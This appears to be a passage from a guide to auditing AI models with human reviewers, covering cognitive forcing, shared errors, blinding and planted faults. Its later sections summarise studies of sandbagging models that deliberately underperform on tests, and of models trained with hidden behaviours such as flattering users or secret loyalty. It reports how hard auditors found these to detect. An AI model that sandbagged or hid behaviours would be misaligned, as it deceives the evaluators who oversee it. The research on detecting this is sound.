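In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied "cognitive forcing", an idea from medicine, to AI advice. Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think, as a checklist does. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. An AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a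 button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people using these three forcing designs picked the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the immediate group. But people without AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs removed only part of the harm. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the forcing designs didn't significantly reduce how often people followed wrong suggestions. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short wait.

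People found the forcing designs more complex. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

In one direct test, having people decide before they saw the AI's prediction increased overreliance instead of reducing it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 300 people to predict which university students would drop out, with help from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half made their own first and could then change it. The odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer were about 58% higher for people who decided first. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

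Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought hard about a case were more open to the AI's view. The type of task may also matter. The meal task offered about ten ingredients, so a person who made a mistake rarely made the same one as the AI. The student task had only two possible answers, dropping out or graduating, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong agreed with it, and that agreement may have stopped them from thinking further. The result also rests on only four wrong AI predictions, which were the same for every participant.

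Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found more direct evidence of a problem with shared mistakes. In their last experiment, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one part they saw an AI's answer immediately, and in another they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Overall accuracy was about the same. When people saw a wrong answer, they accepted it less often if they had answered first. But their first answers matched 26% of the AI's wrong answers, and the system never showed them those cases again. In total, they agreed with 38% of the AI's wrong answers when they answered first, compared with 28% when they saw its answers immediately.

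An audit that checks only disagreements has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the model was wrong on 150 of 1,000 claims, and the reviewer made the same mistake on 45 of them, or on 105 if the reviewer and the model shared a tendency to err. Checking only disagreements would therefore miss 30% to 70% of the model's errors. The team should also check a random sample of the claims on which everyone agrees.

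These trials measured people's final answers, after they had seen the AI's. An auditor can instead record the reviewer's answer before she sees the AI's and not let her change it, so that the AI can't influence it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who never saw the AI's recommendations misclassified 4% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with about a third for those who saw them. That task was easy, however, and reviewers who can't judge a claim on their own won't produce a useful first answer.

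### Settling disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that keeping human and AI judgements independent led to better decisions than giving one person the AI's advice, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip. A person and an AI each judged a case, and if they disagreed, a second person decided.

The arithmetic explains the exception. If both people are right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the final answer is right with probability

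*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*) × *a*

If two people are each right 80% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right 91% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If the people are guessing between two answers, the vote is right only 67.5% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

A majority vote of two reviewers and the model is a good way to make decisions, but auditors shouldn't use it to establish the correct answers in a test, because the model would count as right whenever either reviewer agreed with it. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a model that is right on 60% of claims would appear to be right on 72%. If a third reviewer broke ties instead, the model would appear to be right on about 58%. Opening the file and establishing the facts is better still.

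### Hiding the model's name and record

Reviewers may judge a model's outputs differently if they know that it comes from a famous company or that it scored 97% on the vendor's own test. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people followed an AI more when they read that it was highly accurate, although its real accuracy never changed. Using such a figure can be sensible, but an audit is supposed to produce new evidence about the model. If the vendor's figure has influenced the reviewers, a manager who reads both the figure and the audit will count the figure twice.

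An audit team can keep information about a model without letting it affect reviewers' individual judgements. Someone outside the review removes the model's name and logo from the outputs, and reviewers see the vendor's figures only after submitting their verdicts. If the task has no single correct answer, such as writing to a bereaved customer, that person can mix in letters by human staff and ask reviewers to rate them all. Nobody appears to have tested whether these steps improve model auditors' verdicts.

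Hiding a model's name may not work, because reviewers can sometimes recognise the model by its style. The team should ask them at the end to guess which model they reviewed. If most guess correctly, their earlier opinions of the model may have affected the result.

### Planting faults to test the auditors

An audit tests the model, and a planted fault tests the auditors. Suppose a colleague secretly adds 20 claims with wrong recommendations to the original 200, and the reviewers catch 15 of them. They also find 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 75% of them, so the model probably made

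12 / 0.75 = 16 errors

The model's accuracy on the 200 claims would then be 92% instead of 94%. This estimate is rough because the true catch rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, which would put the number of errors between 13 and 24. It is also too high if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones. The team must leave the planted claims out of the model's score.

Researchers have also planted faults in whole models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless but had odd habits. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained them. Under fixed rules, the auditors succeeded only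 if they were at least 90% sure of each sandbagger, were no more than 50% suspicious of each harmless model, and provided understandable evidence.

The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours, or 32 per model, and classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. In a second phase, they had up to 80 more hours and were allowed to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by declaring every model harmless.

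These numbers don't show how often auditors fail in general, because the exercise had only one audit team and very few models, and the other team was trying to fool the auditors. But the exercise does show why a test of auditors should include harmless models. If Taylor and colleagues had counted only the sandbaggers that the auditors caught, a team that flagged every model would have had a perfect score. Auditors who know that someone has planted faults may also be more suspicious than in a normal audit, so it is better to plant a few faults in routine work than to announce a special test.

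Preparing such models takes skill, but auditors can reuse existing ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They had an AI investigator, rather than human auditors, look for these behaviours. Even with ten guesses per attempt, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. Some tools that revealed useful evidence in separate tests didn't help the investigator, which sometimes failed to use them or to draw the right conclusion. Human auditors could have the same difficulty, so a company should test a new tool with the people who will use it.

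### Combining auditors

Several auditors are better than one if their mistakes differ. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one auditor's rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four independent ratings has a reliability of 0.8.

A bias that all four auditors share remains in full in their average rating, as in the earlier example of reviewers who all met a severe error last. The reliability of 0.8 does not reveal this bias, because ratings can be very consistent and all be too low. Shuffling the files helps because fewer auditors may then meet the error last. If meeting it last lowers a rating by 0.3 points and only two of the four auditors meet it last, the average falls by 0.15 points.

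Auditors should also submit their ratings before they discuss the model, because discussion may lead them to adopt one another's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of four ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.62. Calculating the reliability from their agreement would give 0.92, because auditors who have influenced one another agree more.

Having four auditors rate every file takes four times as much work as having one do it, so a company may prefer to have all four rate a shared sample and divide the remaining files among them. If their ratings of the shared sample hardly differ, the company should check whether they worked independently before relying on their agreement.

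### Ratings and the final report

After reviewers submit their verdicts, they can give the three trust ratings: how often they expect the model to be right, how comfortable they are with it, and whether they would let it decide. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between people's trust ratings and how often they agreed with the AI, so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. An auditor who wants to know how reviewers will behave needs to observe their behavior as well as ask for their ratings.

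Auditors should then compare the reviewers' estimates with the measured accuracy. Participants in a study by He and colleagues expected about six right answers in ten from an AI that gave eight. In an audit, a gap like this is a reason to talk to the reviewer before dismissing her estimate. She may have overreacted to a memorable error, or she may have noticed that the test included no claims from the storm season.

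The audit report should give the manager the figures together with the reasons to doubt them. For the claims model, it might state that 188 of 200 recommendations appeared to be right, and that the true rate is plausibly between 90% and 97% if the reviewers caught every error. It would add that they caught only 15 of 20 planted errors, so the model's accuracy on the test claims was probably closer to 92%. It should also mention any rule the team changed during the audit.

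Before deciding, the manager could write down how accurate she expects the model to be next year, and how far off that estimate might be. If she writes "94%, give or take one", the report hasn't made the uncertainty clear to her, and the reviewers should explain it before she signs anything.
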